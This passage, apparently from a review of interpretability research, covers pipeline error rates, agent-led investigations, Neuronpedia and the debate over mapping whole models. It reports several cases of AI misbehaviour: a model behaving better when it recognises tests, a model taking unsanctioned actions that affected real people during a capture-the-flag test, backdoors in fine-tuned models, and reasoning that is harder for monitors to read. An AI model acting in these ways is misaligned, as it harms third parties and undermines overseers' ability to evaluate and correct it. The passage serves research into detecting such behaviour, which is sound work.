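For four stages to handle 90% of cases correctly overall, each would have to handle about 97.4% correctly, assuming the stages fail independently. That assumption is a guess. If each stage handled 90% correctly, the overall figure would be 90% if they all failed on the same difficult cases, but only 60% if no two failed on the same case.

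The published scores for real methods cannot simply be put into this formula, because a dictionary's share of explained variance, an attribution graph's replacement score and a label's accuracy measure different things. The earlier probe example also shows that explained variance may be a poor guide to how well a method answers a particular question. To get a real figure for the whole system, a team would have to plant known behaviours in a model and count how many the system recovers correctly.

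The final causal test can reject a wrong trace or description, which makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it cannot recover the 100 cases that the first stage never found. Nobody would know that those cases were missing.

Adding a second method at a stage can recover some of the losses. If two independent methods each succeed 90% of the time, and the causal test can identify the correct result, the stage fails only when both methods fail, which happens 1% of the time. With two such methods at every stage, 96% of cases would survive. Real methods are less independent. Two dictionaries trained on the same recordings could miss the same rare feature, and two labels written by the same language model could repeat its mistakes. If a neuron circuit and a transcoder graph are both traced with attention frozen, neither would explain the attention pattern. A second method therefore helps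 most when it relies on different data or assumptions, even if it is less accurate.

### Agents as investigators

In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand one attribution graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words, so few teams could examine thousands of cases that way. According to Nanda and colleagues, one of the field's successes is that researchers have systematised some investigations enough for AI agents to carry them out.

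Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models. Using these neurons required no extra training or labels. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This suits a shared system because an agent can start with neurons as soon as a question comes up, and researchers can train a probe later if the question turns out to be important.

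The same study compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the corresponding neuron of the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours such as backdoors in the fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. An outside evaluator who only asked the models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

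An agent that tries many ideas will also find more false ones. If it tests 200 unrelated units and accepts any result with a 5% chance of occurring by luck, it should expect ten false discoveries. Requiring a chance of 0.025% for each unit would keep the risk of any false discovery below 5%, but would make the agent miss weak real effects. Testing only the agent's final claims, on held-out data, avoids this trade-off. The system must log every attempt, including failures, so that others can count them.

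Caution is also needed when an agent investigates a model from the same developer. For example, a Claude agent investigating a Claude model may find the same explanations plausible as the model does. Using agents from another company would reduce this risk, as would causal tests with fixed criteria.

### What laboratories have done with their largest models

Investigations of commercial models have mostly asked why a model did one particular thing.

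| Model | Question | Method | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Does it behave well because it recognises tests? | Steering vector | Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Why did it answer English prompts in other languages? | NLA | Mismatched examples found in the training data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Why did it ignore a wrong result from a calculator? | NLA | An attribution graph agreed |
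| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | What did it think it was attacking? | Written reasoning and later questioning | The two agreed, but both are text |

The second row is in some respects the best corroborated, because the cause was in data that people could read, outside the model. The third is supported by two methods based on internal activations. The fourth concerns the most serious behaviour and has the least published evidence from inside the model.

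Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to conduct its own investigation of that incident and the other three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a later case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge, affecting real people and organisations. The AISI testers had deliberately turned on internet access, so a false belief about being offline cannot explain the behaviour in the same way. Anthropic studied one of the nine transcripts in depth and reviewed the other eight, and an independent report appeared at the same time.

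Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says his team has invested heavily in investigating both sets of incidents. He notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. He adds that reading the text may become less useful because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

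Outside researchers may soon also be able to study the internals of such models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One, Goodfire, plans to place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, plans to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire has not yet published results from this work.

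### Neuronpedia as a first version

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, is the closest thing to a shared system that anyone can use. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and visitors can search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Each unit has a page with the text that activates it most, the output tokens it promotes and a box for trying new text. The site can also produce attribution graphs and steer models. Other programs can use all of these features, so an agent could work with the site directly.

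Besides SAEs, its collection now includes transcoders, NLAs, the J-lens, a browser for attention heads and a version of circuit tracing that covers attention. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations contributed by the community. Even if each explanation described a different new neuron, they would cover only 15% of the new neurons. Kimi K3 alone has about 29 times as many expert neurons as the number of neurons added.

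Most of the models on the site have between a few hundred million and 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B is the largest whose name includes its size. The site also lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it has no Kimi models. Its five terabytes of data is much less than the 33 terabytes Goodfire needed for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, because the site doesn't aim to keep every activation.

Methods on a shared website may cover different models. The attribution graph demonstration uses the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, while the J++ lens demonstration uses Qwen3.6-27B. To follow one question from start to finish, a researcher needs every method on one model. Gemma 3 27B would be a good choice because SAEs, transcoders and an NLA already exist for it. Neuronpedia hosts SAEBench results, but a shared system would also need to run the same causal test on neurons, latents and descriptions, using the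 same prompts.

### Map everything or answer one question at a time

Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. In the passages of his essay quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he compares the work to a crossword, because explained neurons constrain the explanations of their neighbours.

A more complete explanation of a model could help because researchers can compare the explanations of connected neurons. Suppose each neuron has strong connections to ten others. If researchers have explained a random 1% of the neurons, an explained neuron has on average 0.1 explained neighbours, so they usually have nothing to compare it with. At 50%, the average is five. The number of connections with an explanation at both ends grows with the square of the share explained.

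But researchers can start with one neuron and work outwards along its strongest connections instead of choosing neurons at random. Most of the explained neurons will then soon have explained neighbours, even when the region is a tiny part of the model. This gives researchers much of the benefit of the crossword, where each answer helps check the ones it crosses, without a complete map. Cammarata's argument is stronger for broad concepts like deception, where nobody knows in advance which region to explore. Agreement between neighbours is also limited evidence, because the same language model could label both of them wrongly in compatible ways.

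Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced in December 2025 that they had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and would work on specific safety problems instead. They name several obstacles that remain after years of work: features spread across layers, backup pathways that confound causal tests, sparse autoencoder errors that show no sign of going away, and agents whose behaviour depends on many steps and tool calls. Models that are interpretable by design are still not cheap enough for frontier use. Newer models also show behaviour worth investigating that earlier models did not, such as recognising when they are being tested.

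Nanda's team now judges work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a problem in future models, and tries the simplest methods first. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, SAEs did not beat the steering vector. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for that problem. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but fail on strategic deception.

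Critics of the change object that nobody can plan a scientific breakthrough by starting from its applications. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. The bracket-counting circuit from that work partly supports him, since it predicted an error nobody had looked for, but the model was small and had an unusual design.

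AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more sceptical. It compares large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. This is a good argument against insisting on neurons as the only level of explanation, but a less convincing one against looking inside models. Meteorologists do measure pressure and temperature within the atmosphere, and they find out every day whether their forecasts were right. Researchers can similarly look inside a model and check their predictions by intervening on coarse units, such as a direction for test awareness.

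Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalise.

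Two of the largest groups have moved away from complete decomposition, for partly different reasons. DeepMind was disappointed with the methods, among other reasons, whereas Lindsey first cites the urgent need to explain incidents and to monitor models that write down less of their reasoning. Neither decision shows that a complete map is impossible, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule one out. The two sides don't need to agree to share a system, because the recordings and tests for a narrow investigation could also become part of a larger map.

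### Covering a question and covering a model

Suppose a model has a million units, and an auditor explains the 200 that determine whether it refuses a request. If changing those units has the predicted effect in 95% of new cases, the auditor has explained refusal well but has covered only 0.02% of the model. How well an explanation predicts one behavior is very weak evidence of how much of the model it covers, and vice versa, so anyone who claims to have "explained" a large model should specify whether they mean that they can predict a behavior or that they have covered most of the units.

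| What researchers have shown | Largest model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running lie-detection probes at speed | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion parameters | One question, on 371 samples |
| Training and steering with an SAE | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1 trillion | Part of one layer |
| Investigating particular behaviours | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, sizes unpublished | A few questions |
| Tracing single outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | About a quarter of the prompts tried |
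| SAEs for every layer | A Qwen model with 35 billion | Every layer, with reconstruction errors |
| Classifying neurons by their main job | Qwen3-32B, in a preliminary audit | Most neurons, by a disputed standard |
| Checking a dictionary against known units | Korznikov and colleagues' five-layer model | One layer |

None of these results covers all five jobs for a trillion-parameter model. Some studies give evidence on particular questions about the largest commercial models, but the broadest attempts to cover a whole model stop at around 35 billion parameters. The exception is Cammarata's brief report of similar neurons in Kimi K3.

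The kind of coverage an auditor needs depends on the claim. One good unit and a convincing intervention could be enough to show that Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently because it recognised tests. To show that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its developers, the auditor would have to rule out such mechanisms in every unexplained part, including whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, so even a well-tested explanation of one part would not be enough.
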